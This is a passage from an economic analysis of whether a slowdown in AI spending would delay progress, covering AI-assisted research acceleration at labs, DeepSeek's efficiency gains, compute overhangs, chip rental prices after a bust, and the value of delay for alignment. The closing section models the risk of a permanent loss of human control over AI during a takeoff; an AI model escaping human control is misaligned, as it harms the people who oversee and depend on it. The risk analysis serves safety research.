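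An appendix to the paper adds labour to the second equation, weighting labour at 67% and experimental compute at 33%. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth then reduces the horizon's growth by about 45%, instead of the original 50%. Adding labour makes little difference because companies cannot hire fast enough.

AI labour can grow faster than human labour. If a lab's compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, the same formula implies that its research labour, people and agents together, would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year to keep the horizon on its old path. That is conceivable for agents, which a lab can copy. But the formula lets labour substitute for experiments without limit, and agents' ideas are of little use if the lab cannot test them. The agents also run on compute, so a lab short of chips would have to ration them along with its experiments.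 Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers at OpenAI used up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day.

The strongest evidence that AI is already speeding up research comes from Anthropic. Over eleven weeks from August to October 2026, METR staff examined the company's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They found that Anthropic's models had gained about 29 points a year since October 2025 on an index that combines many test scores, up from about 15 before. METR estimated that the models were improving 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

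METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It also judged that changes in the growth of training compute could not explain the acceleration, as 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports. This second judgement matters most here because, if correct, it would mean that progress now depends less on compute. Outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic removed the supporting evidence from the public version of METR's assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

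A small experiment points in the same direction. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight working hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's final result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8x speed-up. The experiment was a pilot with only one task, which had an unusually clear measure of success.

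OpenAI's figures are more mixed. In October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that serve its models. OpenAI also found that its researchers were running more experiments than ever, but eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the company's compute had grown substantially over the same period, so the increase may be due as much to added compute as to agents.

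Google DeepMind reported in October that it had found no significant acceleration. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab credited the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). That fits the Whitfill theory well. But a few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported in November.

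The labs' results may differ because Anthropic is ahead, or because its index favours tasks with answers that a computer can check. The second explanation has some support. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in November METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Choosing a good research question is more like designing an evaluation than like speeding up a script.

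*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data from real work inside OpenAI and Google. One extrapolation puts the 80% horizon of the best models in September 2026 at 26.7 hours. OpenAI's data implied about 12 minutes, and Google's about nine. Some tasks researchers give agents may be impossible, which would make the two companies' figures too low. Even so, a lab that can rely on its agents only for very short tasks still needs people to direct them, and is a long way from replacing lost compute with AI labour.

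### Would the milestones come first?

A spending slowdown can delay only milestones that AI has not yet reached, and the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, expects a decisive one very soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

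They calculate from METR's figures that AI has sped up Anthropic's overall progress by a factor of 1.7, then extend that trend in several ways. A linear extrapolation gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating researchers' self-reported productivity gains gives mid-2028. Their main simulation, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 estimate, has a median of February 2027.

If AI assistance multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7 and halving compute growth multiplied it by 0.5, the lab would still advance at 85% of its historical pace. That figure is probably too high, because the lab would also have less compute for its AI agents.

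There are good reasons to discount the 2027 date. The forecast relies heavily on one estimate of one company, and the group published it quickly and warned of possible modelling errors. Less than three months earlier, the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) also found that measurable progress in 2025 had moved at about 65% of the pace predicted in the group's earlier scenario, a figure later raised to about 75%. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in compute and staff to slow progress, before accounting for automated research, but they think automation will soon outweigh that effect.

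If they are right about 2027, the shortfall that analysts expect would come too late to prevent the milestone. Spending forecasts for 2027 are all above the 2026 level, and most of the data centres that will open that year are already under construction. Slower growth in compute could then affect only how fast the AI researchers improve themselves, since they would need chips for their experiments. If the milestone is instead due in the 2030s, a shortfall starting in 2028 would have years to build up, and delays as long as those in the Whitfill forecast become plausible. A bust early in 2027 could matter on either timetable, because buyers can cancel chip orders in time to leave labs short before the end of the year.

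## Does a shortage of compute make AI more efficient?

Developers who are short of compute have a stronger reason to use it well, and Chinese companies with limited access to American chips have made real efficiency gains. But developers also need compute to discover better methods, and some methods deliver their full benefit only in very large training runs. A tenfold cut in compute would therefore probably delay a given capability by two to three years. That delay is much shorter than one might expect from a permanent cap, but longer than the success of Chinese models suggests.

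The argument that a shortage makes AI more efficient starts from the compute that labs waste when they race each other. OpenMined's *GPU demand is (~1Mx) distorted by efficiency problems which are being solved* describes a lab that can train a model in three months for $100 million or in eight months for $10 million. If being first attracts customers, staff and investors, it makes sense for a rich lab to spend the extra $90 million. A lab that can't get the chips has to train more efficiently instead.

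The opposing case is that researchers rarely know whether an idea works until they have trained models with it. Sastry and colleagues (2024) note in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that more compute lets researchers run more experiments. The Whitfill forecast also depends on this link between compute and experiments.

### What DeepSeek saved

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. Nvidia designed the H800 for China after the American export controls of October 2022, giving it slower links between chips than the H100.

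DeepSeek (2024) describes several techniques that reduced the cost of V3. The techniques work on tokens, the word fragments that a language model takes in and produces.

| Technique | How it saves compute or memory | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Each token passes through only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters | In use since at least 2017; DeepSeek refined it |
| Latent attention | The model keeps a compressed record of the text so far | DeepSeek's previous model, V2 |
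| 8-bit arithmetic | Shorter numbers take less memory and less time to process | Earlier research; DeepSeek showed that it works at very large scale |
| Overlapped communication | Chips keep calculating while data travels between them | DeepSeek, for V3 |

Latent attention mainly saves compute when the finished model is running. It shrinks the stored record of earlier text by up to 93.3%, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), so one chip can serve more users at once. Mixture of experts saves compute in both training and inference. V3 uses about an eighteenth of its parameters on each token, but the efficiency gain is less than 18-fold because a model of the same size that used all its parameters would perform better. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) puts the gain from mixture of experts at about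 twofold.

DeepSeek reported that V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours to train, or $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. That figure leaves out earlier research and test runs. If the final run's share of DeepSeek's research and development compute spending matched what Denain and Wu found at Z.ai and MiniMax, the total compute bill was between $24 million and $46 million. The $5.6 million also excludes the cost of training the R1-series reasoning model whose output V3 learned from.

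V3's training run used about as much compute as expected for a model of its design. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas to V3's published size and training data and predicted about 2.5 million chip-hours, slightly fewer than DeepSeek reported.

It is hard to show that scarcity caused these savings. It most likely led to overlapped communication, since slow links were the H800's main handicap. It is a poor explanation for mixture of experts, which Google researchers had developed years earlier with plenty of chips. Latent attention and 8-bit arithmetic would save any company money, and nobody knows what DeepSeek would have built with unlimited H100s. The shortage was also only partial. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia.

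DeepSeek also adopted more innovations than it invented. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 17 innovations in V3, of which DeepSeek had developed five. Even that share may be too high, because developers tend to cite their own work. DeepSeek then built R1 on V3's architecture, which carried over its savings. Z.ai and MiniMax spend a smaller share of their spending on experiments than OpenAI does, which is consistent with copying tested methods but could have other explanations.

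### How much compute did past discoveries need?

Barnett's study is the most direct test of whether new methods need large experiments. He took 36 innovations used in V3 or Meta's Llama 3 and added up the compute used in the experiments reported in the papers that introduced them.

Many of the 36 innovations had needed very little compute. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. V3's training run took roughly 70,000 times as much. Nine of the innovations needed almost no calculation because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics, though engineers sometimes needed many chips to test them. Barnett found that about half of the 36 would still have been possible if each researcher had been limited to eight H100s.

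The compute needed to develop an innovation is rising fast, however. Excluding innovations that needed almost none, it grew about 2.5-fold a year. By Barnett's figures, the compute a dollar buys grew only 1.3-fold a year, so the cost of a typical innovation roughly doubled annually. If the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of what DeepSeek used to train V3. A compute limit that would have been harmless in 2017 could then stop much of the research.

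Papers seldom report failed experiments, so the true totals are higher than these numbers. But Barnett measured what researchers used, which may be more than they needed. With fewer chips, they could have run smaller experiments and dropped weak ideas sooner. His sample also leaves out the unpublished methods of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and everything done after a model's initial training, including the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models.

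Gundlach and colleagues asked where past efficiency gains came from. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) had estimated that a developer using 2012 methods would have needed about 22,000 times as much compute to match a 2023 model.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce that gain by training small models with and without particular improvements. Most improvements gave less than a twofold gain, and their effects overlapped. Judging by their separate effects, one set of changes should have given a 21.7-fold gain, but together they gave only 7.9-fold. This counts against the idea that a lab short of chips could find ten small savings and multiply them together.

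The large gains depended on scale. The researchers compared transformers with LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, the researchers estimated that the switch to transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, reduced it by a further factor of 3.7. Together the two changes account for 88% of the gains the researchers could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

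| | Ho and colleagues | Gundlach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain, 2012–2023 | 22,000× | 3,360× |
| Average gain per year | 2.8× | 2.1× |
| Share due to the transformer (log scale) | About 20% | 72% |

If this is right, part of what analysts count as better methods is the effect of more compute. A lab that adopted the transformer in 2018 and made no other changes to its methods would have seen its advantage over LSTMs grow every year because it was training bigger models. That advantage would have stopped growing if the lab's compute had stopped growing. A shortage could also cause researchers to miss the next such discovery, because a method that helps only at scale looks unremarkable in a small test.

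The evidence for this is weaker than the precise numbers suggest. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the figure of 352 is a very long extrapolation, and small errors in the slope would change it a lot. The study also stops in 2023, before reasoning models. Using a different method, Whitfill and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about 3.5-fold a year, which is closer to Ho's figure.

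Barnett's findings and Gundlach's are compatible. Researchers discovered the transformer with eight chips, but only developers with enormous training runs got its full benefit. A shortage of compute may therefore do less to prevent such discoveries than to limit how much developers gain from them.

### The 13-fold fall in cost

A more famous figure, which makes efficiency gains look almost unstoppable, is that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of an Epoch AI study). In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. Cheaper hardware can explain only a small part of that drop.

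But the figure measures the cost of running a model, not of training one. A lab that can answer old questions for a thirteenth of the price may not be able to train its next model that cheaply. It may have spent heavily on a large model first, then used that model's output to train a small, cheap one. The cost falls fastest just after a capability appears, at 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later, perhaps because the first seller can briefly charge a premium.

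Costs have also fallen unevenly. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast it could reshape* (2026) reports that costs on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, barely changed between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped suddenly.

Customers may see much less of the saving. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) tracked the posted prices of 3,208 models and found that the price of a given quality roughly halved each year. But the price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models use more tokens per task, which cancelled out the lower price per token. Zhu's estimates are sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Excluding those whose questions may have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of models, but it moved the yearly price trend by 0.49 log points, about two-thirds of the main estimate.

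More efficient inference indirectly helps a lab that is short of compute, because chips no longer needed to serve customers can run experiments. But how soon the lab can build a new frontier model depends more on training efficiency, which improves two- to fourfold a year, more slowly than inference efficiency.

### Who benefits from better methods?

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more people can afford to reach a given capability. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The performance effect is that everyone, including the leading developers, gets a better model for the same money. Tucker and colleagues introduced both terms in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*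 (2020), where the scarce resource was data.

Suppose a dangerous capability costs $4 billion to train today, and that each year better methods and cheaper hardware together quadruple what a dollar of training spending buys. Three developers keep their budgets constant. For each developer, the table shows what the model it can train in a later year would cost to train today.

| Year | Leading lab ($1bn) | Smaller company ($100m) | Research group ($1m) |
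|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1bn | $100m | $1m |
| 1 | **$4bn** | $400m | $4m |
| 3 | $64bn | **$6.4bn** | $64m |
| 6 | $4.1tn | $410bn | **$4.1bn** |

The bold figures mark the first row in which each developer has the capability. When the research group reaches it, the leading lab's effective spending is a thousand times as high. Pilz and colleagues conclude that the largest spenders will usually encounter new dangers first and may be able to use their stronger models to defend against weaker ones. This defence may fail in fields such as biotechnology, where attack could be much easier than defence. The lead also shrinks if a task has a performance ceiling, beyond which a better model is no more useful.

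In practice, leading labs have raised their budgets every year, which widens the gap. A shortfall would narrow it. If the leading lab in the example tripled its spending annually, it would reach the capability after about seven months instead of twelve, while the smaller company would still take 32. The shortfall would therefore give governments five more months to prepare for the dangerous capability, but only 20 months instead of 25 to respond between its first appearance and its spread.

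The spread can be much faster than in this example, because people can download models that others have paid to train. In 2025 the best open models that ran on a consumer graphics card were at most a year behind the frontier, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

### How much delay would a cut buy?

A lab with a tenth of the compute needed to train a model can train an equally capable one once its methods are ten times as efficient. If efficiency grows by a factor of g a year, that takes ln(10)/ln(g) years. The growth rates below are illustrative.

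| Yearly gain in training efficiency | Time to offset a halving of compute | Time to offset a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| 4×, if scarcity speeds up savings | 6 months | 20 months |
| 3×, if scarcity makes no difference | 8 months | 25 months |
| 2×, if scarcity slows research | 12 months | 40 months |

Using compute more efficiently shortens the longer delay by only five months, while slower research adds 15 months. Barnett's evidence favours the middle row for a cut that began now, but the estimate moves towards the bottom row later in the decade as experiments require more compute. AI agents that can find improvements with little compute would move it back up the table. If companies can still buy newer hardware during a spending shortfall, they could catch up sooner than these figures suggest.

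China's experience under export controls is a poor guide to a worldwide shortage. DeepSeek took most of its methods from researchers elsewhere, many of whom had more chips. Export controls on one country don't stop researchers elsewhere from developing new methods, but a global bust or an international cap would leave everyone with fewer new methods to borrow. A restriction on all the leading developers should therefore delay progress more than the same restriction on one country.

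No fixed limit on compute would stay effective for long, however. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists gains in algorithmic efficiency among the main threats to governing AI through compute. If efficiency triples each year, a government using a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP to keep a capability out of reach would have to lower the cap to about 3 × 10²⁴ after one year and 10²⁴ after two. Even if efficiency only doubled each year, the government would have to halve the cap annually. Each reduction would restrict more developers and more ordinary uses of AI.

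## Would a bust leave a stock of cheap compute?

A bust would probably leave millions of working AI chips that companies could rent for much less than they paid in late 2026. The low rents might last two or three years. They would help mid-sized developers and people who run existing models more than a lab that wants to train a far larger model.

Safety researchers worry about a compute overhang, a stock of usable compute that would let developers raise capabilities quickly once they chose or were allowed to use it. But people use the term for three different situations.

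A lab may have unused training capacity. If it owns 200,000 linked chips and trains its models on 20,000 of them, it could attempt a run ten times as large at short notice.

A bust may also leave spare chips for running existing models. A commenter on *Cruxes for overhang*, a post by the research group AI Impacts, guesses that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips but could run it on about eight. If so, the training cluster could run about 1,250 copies. The commenter's rule of thumb is that a model three times as large takes nine times as much compute to train but only three times as much to run, so the cluster used to train a larger model could run more copies of it. Someone who stole a trained model could run it on idle chips without doing any training.

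Finally, forced sales can make chips cheap without adding any to the world's supply. Developers who could not afford a large training run before might then be able to.

### When does a jump follow a slowdown?

According to AI Impacts, progress speeds up after a legal cap on training compute only if the cap ends suddenly (or labs evade it) and labs can then largely catch up with where they would have been without it.

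Suppose a cap freezes the largest training run for two years when it would otherwise have grown fivefold a year. If labs can catch up completely, they train a model with 25 times as much compute as soon as the cap ends. If they can only resume the old growth rate, they stay two years behind. AI Impacts expects something in between. Labs learn from each run how to manage a larger one, and a lab that can't scale up also loses the revenue, recruits and data that better models would have brought.

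The post leaves aside jumps caused by cheaper chips or new money, so its conditions need some adapting to a bust.

| Condition for a jump | After a legal cap | After a bust |
|---|---|---|
| Unused compute builds up | Likely, if customers keep buying chips to run existing models | Unlikely, because few new chips arrive |
| The restraint ends suddenly | Possible, if a law expires or a court strikes it down | Less likely, because lenders usually return gradually |
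| Labs can catch up | Partly, since they keep their income and staff | Less, since they may have lost both |

The stock of compute is close to its maximum when a bust begins. A surviving lab could still train a larger model by taking over other companies' chips or moving its own from serving customers to training. OpenAI used about half its compute for inference in 2025, so losing half its customers would free about a quarter of its chips, but it would also lose the income that pays for them.

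A mere shortfall in spending caused by expensive credit would leave even less cheap compute behind. AI Impacts says the overhang argument clearly does not apply when compute becomes more expensive, because companies buy less of it and no unused stock builds up.

### From default to cheap rents

Neoclouds would probably default first. Feeley (2026), in *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, argues that the chips these companies pledged to lenders lose value faster than the companies repay the loans. When a loan falls due, those chips can no longer secure a new loan of the same size.

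Chips could keep running after a default. Under a $5 billion debt deal from 2025, if xAI defaults, its lenders can take over its Colossus cluster of 200,000 chips and rent it to other AI companies until they get their money back. But lenders may struggle to run it. McNulty (2026) points out in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* that about 9% of such chips fail each year and that the cluster's value depends on a team that could leave.

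Lenders who don't want to run a data centre can sell it. An expert interviewed for *What happens if your neocloud fails?* (Kulp, 2026) expects a failed neocloud's assets to pass to new owners at a new price, not to disappear.

The lower price reduces what the owner needs to earn. Suppose a neocloud paid $40,000 for each chip and its share of the server, and planned to recover the money over four years. It needs to earn $1.14 an hour per chip before interest, power and staff. A buyer who pays $10,000 for the same chip a year later, with three years to recover it, needs 38 cents.

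The buyer will still charge whatever tenants are willing to pay, so a change of owner doesn't lower rents by itself. Rents fall when there are more chips than tenants want at the old price. They can then stay low because the buyer, having bought at a discount, can profit at rents that would have bankrupted the previous owner.

Electricity would not keep rents high either. If a chip draws 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, and power costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs 16 cents an hour. An owner who can rent out the chip for a dollar an hour will normally keep it running. But if a site has no spare power capacity, the owner may scrap old chips to make way for more efficient ones.

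Nvidia could delay the forced sales by continuing to back its customers. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* compares this role to a central bank's.

### The first price cuts

Rents for AI chips rose for most of 2026 but fell in November. SpaceX cut the rent on small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips, which SpaceX then offered to new tenants at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market price. SpaceX资讯's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (2026), a repost of a Chinese news report, gives these figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

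Brokers told The Information that some AI start-ups had also rented more chips than they needed and were quietly looking for subtenants (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*). One of these start-ups earns tens of millions of dollars a month, according to *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026), so it was not subletting out of desperation.

None of this amounts to a bust. Rents for the B200, a Blackwell chip, were still 48% higher in late November than in late August. They then rose 4.7% in a week to $9.52 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). SemiAnalysis itself does not think the market has peaked.

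The surplus chips are also in groups too small for a much larger training run. Elon Musk said that rents were falling for groups of about 5,000 chips or fewer, while some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive (EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026)). SpaceX rents out chips, so he has an interest in saying this, but the claim makes technical sense because chips training one model have to exchange results constantly, whereas copies of a finished model can run in separate buildings.

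According to Parekh, JPMorgan expects chip makers to ship 23.3 million AI chips in 2027, up from 16.3 million in 2026. The new export limits on Chinese companies may also free up chips in Southeast Asia for other customers.

If rents fall, cheaper AI services may attract enough new use to fill the chips again. The evidence is mixed. Ramp, a company that handles business spending, found that its customers' spending on AI tokens rose 42% in July but only 1.5% in August and September combined. Its co-chief executive, Eric Glyman, thinks many office tasks don't need a smarter model, so further price cuts lead to little extra use. But in the week to 15 November, spending was 12% higher than a month earlier, because use had risen 27% while prices had fallen 11%.

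### The price of a large training run

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses about 30 times as much compute as DeepSeek's V3. An H100 delivers around 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in a large run, so the calculation is:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

At $2.50 an hour that costs $174 million, and at $1 it costs $69 million.

The same calculation for late 2026 treats a B200 as 2.25 times as fast as an H100, roughly in line with Nvidia's specifications. The run then takes about 31 million chip-hours on B200s. It still takes 69 million on H200s, which have more memory than H100s but calculate at the same speed. The table uses list prices from Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* and, for March, the spot price from Tunguz's *GPU Spot Prices Surge 114% in Six Weeks* (2026).

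| Chip | Rent per hour | Cost of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| H100, hypothetical price after a bust | $1.00 | $69 million |
| H100, median list price, November 2026 | $3.92 | $272 million |
| H200, SpaceX's offer for early 2027 | $5.00 | $347 million |
| B200, early March 2026 | $2.31 | $71 million |
| B200, late November 2026 | $9.52 | $294 million |

The newest B200 rental price in the table is four times the price in early March 2026, so it would have to fall by about three-quarters just to return to that level. Compute that seems cheap after a crash might therefore cost no less than it did in March.

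SpaceX's H200s are also a worse buy for training than the B200, even at a discount. Tenants are presumably paying for the H200's memory, which is useful for running large models. This suggests inference customers would outbid many training customers for such chips.

These prices are rough. In mid-October, H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in actual deals but were advertised at $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). Large customers can pay less. *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion* (Downing, 2026) describes a five-year contract that works out at about $1.60 per chip-hour. Neither company has said what the chips are, but if they match the H100, Tencent could do the run for $111 million.

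A developer also needs compute for experiments. If the final run takes 10–23% of research and development compute spending, as Denain and Wu found, a developer with a $69 million final run would spend $300 million to $690 million in total. A company that copies published methods could spend less, but still more than a university department could afford.

### What happened to the fibre

People who expect a useful stock of leftover compute often point to the telecoms bust. Alderson estimates in *Are we really repeating the telecoms crash with AI datacenters?* that companies spent around $2 trillion laying 80–90 million miles of optical fibre between 1995 and 2000. Divergent Compute's *Dark Fiber, Again* gives a figure of more than $500 billion for American carriers alone.

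The companies had badly misjudged demand. Industry officials said internet traffic was doubling every 90 days, which would mean a 17-fold rise in a year. It was actually doubling about once a year, according to Gerena's *Beyond the Turmoil*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. Alderson reports that only 2.7% of the fibre was in use by 2002.

The annual price of a fast link between Los Angeles and New York fell 89% in two years, from $1.8 million in 2000 to $590,000 in 2001 and $194,000 in 2002. Global Crossing, Williams Communications and Net2000 all filed for bankruptcy. One analyst told Gerena that buyers could get assets for "one cent on the dollar".

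Smaller companies benefited. US LEC, a phone company in North Carolina, leased cheap lines to reach new customers, then moved those customers onto its own network once it had enough. A mid-sized AI developer could use rented chips in the same way.

*Seeing Double* (O'Trakoun, 2025), another Richmond Fed article, reports that demand "eventually caught up" with supply but doesn't give a date. As a rough estimate, if 2.7% of the fibre was in use in 2002 and traffic kept doubling every year, all of it would have been in use after about five years. It probably took longer, because engineers learned to send more data through each strand.

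AI chips would lose much of their value if they sat idle that long. Fibre lasts for decades, and engineers can increase its capacity by replacing the equipment at each end. Upgrading a data centre means replacing the chips themselves. If new hardware gives 49% more compute per dollar each year, as Epoch AI estimates it did from 2023 to 2025, the rental price of an old chip has to fall by a third annually to stay competitive. After five years it would be 14% of the original price.

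According to IntuitionLabs, the cost of renting an H100 fell from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to $2.83 in February 2026. This rule predicts $2.70 for the later date, but the close match is partly luck, because a severe shortage had raised the 2023 price.

In September 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reported that H100 rents had risen again, by 22% in one month, because companies could not get enough newer chips. The H100 was by then four years old, and according to Second Thoughts, the industry had expected chips to be useful for three to five years. An old chip loses value mainly because better ones become available. If buyers cancelled their orders in a bust, fewer new chips would compete with the old ones, which might stay useful for longer than usual.

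A bust early in 2027 would also leave many owners with nearly new chips. JPMorgan's figures imply that 2026 accounts for more than 60% of the AI chips shipped in 2025 and 2026.

Buildings and grid connections last longer than chips, and Feeley expects them to hold most of the recoverable value. But Pultz, in *Where AI Compute Goes When the Models Stop Getting Better*, argues that remote training centres could stand empty because inference works best near users. The delay caused by distance matters in live conversation, but users would not notice it in a two-hour agent task run from rural Louisiana.

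### Could cheap chips lead to a new kind of AI?

Some people in AI safety worry that a bust would free researchers from the pressure to ship products. With cheap compute and a suspicion that larger language models were a dead end, those researchers might invent a more efficient approach to AI. A common reply is that the chips would lose their value within a few years, before the research produced much.

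The reply is weaker than it looks because early research needs few chips. Barnett found that about half of the 36 innovations he studied would have been possible with eight H100s. Renting eight for a year costs about $275,000 at November's list price and would cost about $70,000 at $1 per chip per hour. The researchers' salaries could easily cost more than the rental at either price, so a bust would make early experiments only somewhat easier. Eight usable chips will also be easy to find long after the large clusters are obsolete.

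Short chip lifetimes matter more once an idea works and needs to be scaled up. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run, and demonstrating a new design's full advantage might take tens of thousands of linked chips. If the chips left over from the bust were no longer usable, the design's inventors would have to raise money for new ones from investors who had just lost heavily on AI.

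The worry also assumes that researchers would have abandoned today's methods. They probably would after a bust caused by a plateau in capabilities. But if expensive credit caused the bust while models were still improving, the surviving labs would have little reason to change methods. Researchers who lost their jobs might try new ones, or they might join those labs.

### Who would gain, and for how long?

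Companies with good credit would gain the most. They could buy powered sites and large clusters cheaply, fill the sites with newer chips later and enter the next boom ahead of their rivals. Frontier labs would benefit if they rent on short terms. SpaceX's customers can leave on 90 days' notice, according to Parekh, so they could demand lower rents. A lab with a long lease would keep paying the old price.

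Mid-sized developers could train models that had been beyond their budgets. People with less money would mainly be able to run more copies of existing models. Pultz cites an Epoch AI estimate that open-weight models are only about four months behind the best closed ones, so both attackers and defenders could be running very capable copies. Chinese companies might want the second-hand chips, though export controls would apply, and governments might buy stranded sites for public research.

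If chip makers kept improving their products at the recent rate, a dollar spent on new hardware three years after the bust would buy 3.3 times as much compute as it did at the time of the bust. By then, developers with old chips would have lost most of their advantage. If the bust stopped new chips from arriving, the advantage could last closer to five years, but the stock would shrink as chips failed. If 9% of working chips failed each year and none were repaired, about three-quarters would still work after three years and 62% after five.

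## Would a slowdown give alignment research useful time?

Alignment research is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. A spending slowdown would probably give researchers more time to do this before very capable systems arrive. How useful that time would be depends on when the slowdown comes and whether safety research keeps its share of the chips, but a shortage of money wouldn't guarantee good timing or protect that share.

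### What is a month worth?

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, puts numbers on the value of delay in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026). The setting is a single frontier lab during a "takeoff", the period between the first AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top human experts at virtually all mental work. The catastrophe in question is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Four quantities determine its probability:

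- Capability is an index that runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end. It rises faster when the lab has more compute and when its AI is better at research.
- Safety knowledge, S, is the stock of methods for aligning, inspecting and testing AI. Adding 0.69 to S halves the danger from every later system.
- State hazard is the danger from AI systems already in use. It builds up with every month that people use them.
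- Step hazard is the danger from training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet. It builds up with each gain in capability, however fast or slow.

The danger in any month is then:

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of capability gains) × e^(−S)

A slower lab still has to take every step, and it spends longer with each dangerous system along the way. Delay therefore reduces the total danger only if safety knowledge grows fast enough to outweigh the extra exposure. For a short pause, after which the lab carries on as before, Gan's rule is:

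value of a month = m × A − w

Here m is the knowledge gained in the month, A is all the hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of the AI the lab already has. At the start of the takeoff, this comes to 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117, so an early month removes roughly a twelfth of the total hazard of 1.386. The value falls to zero just before month 16. By then the lab's AI is already dangerous, and little of the takeoff remains for new knowledge to make safer.

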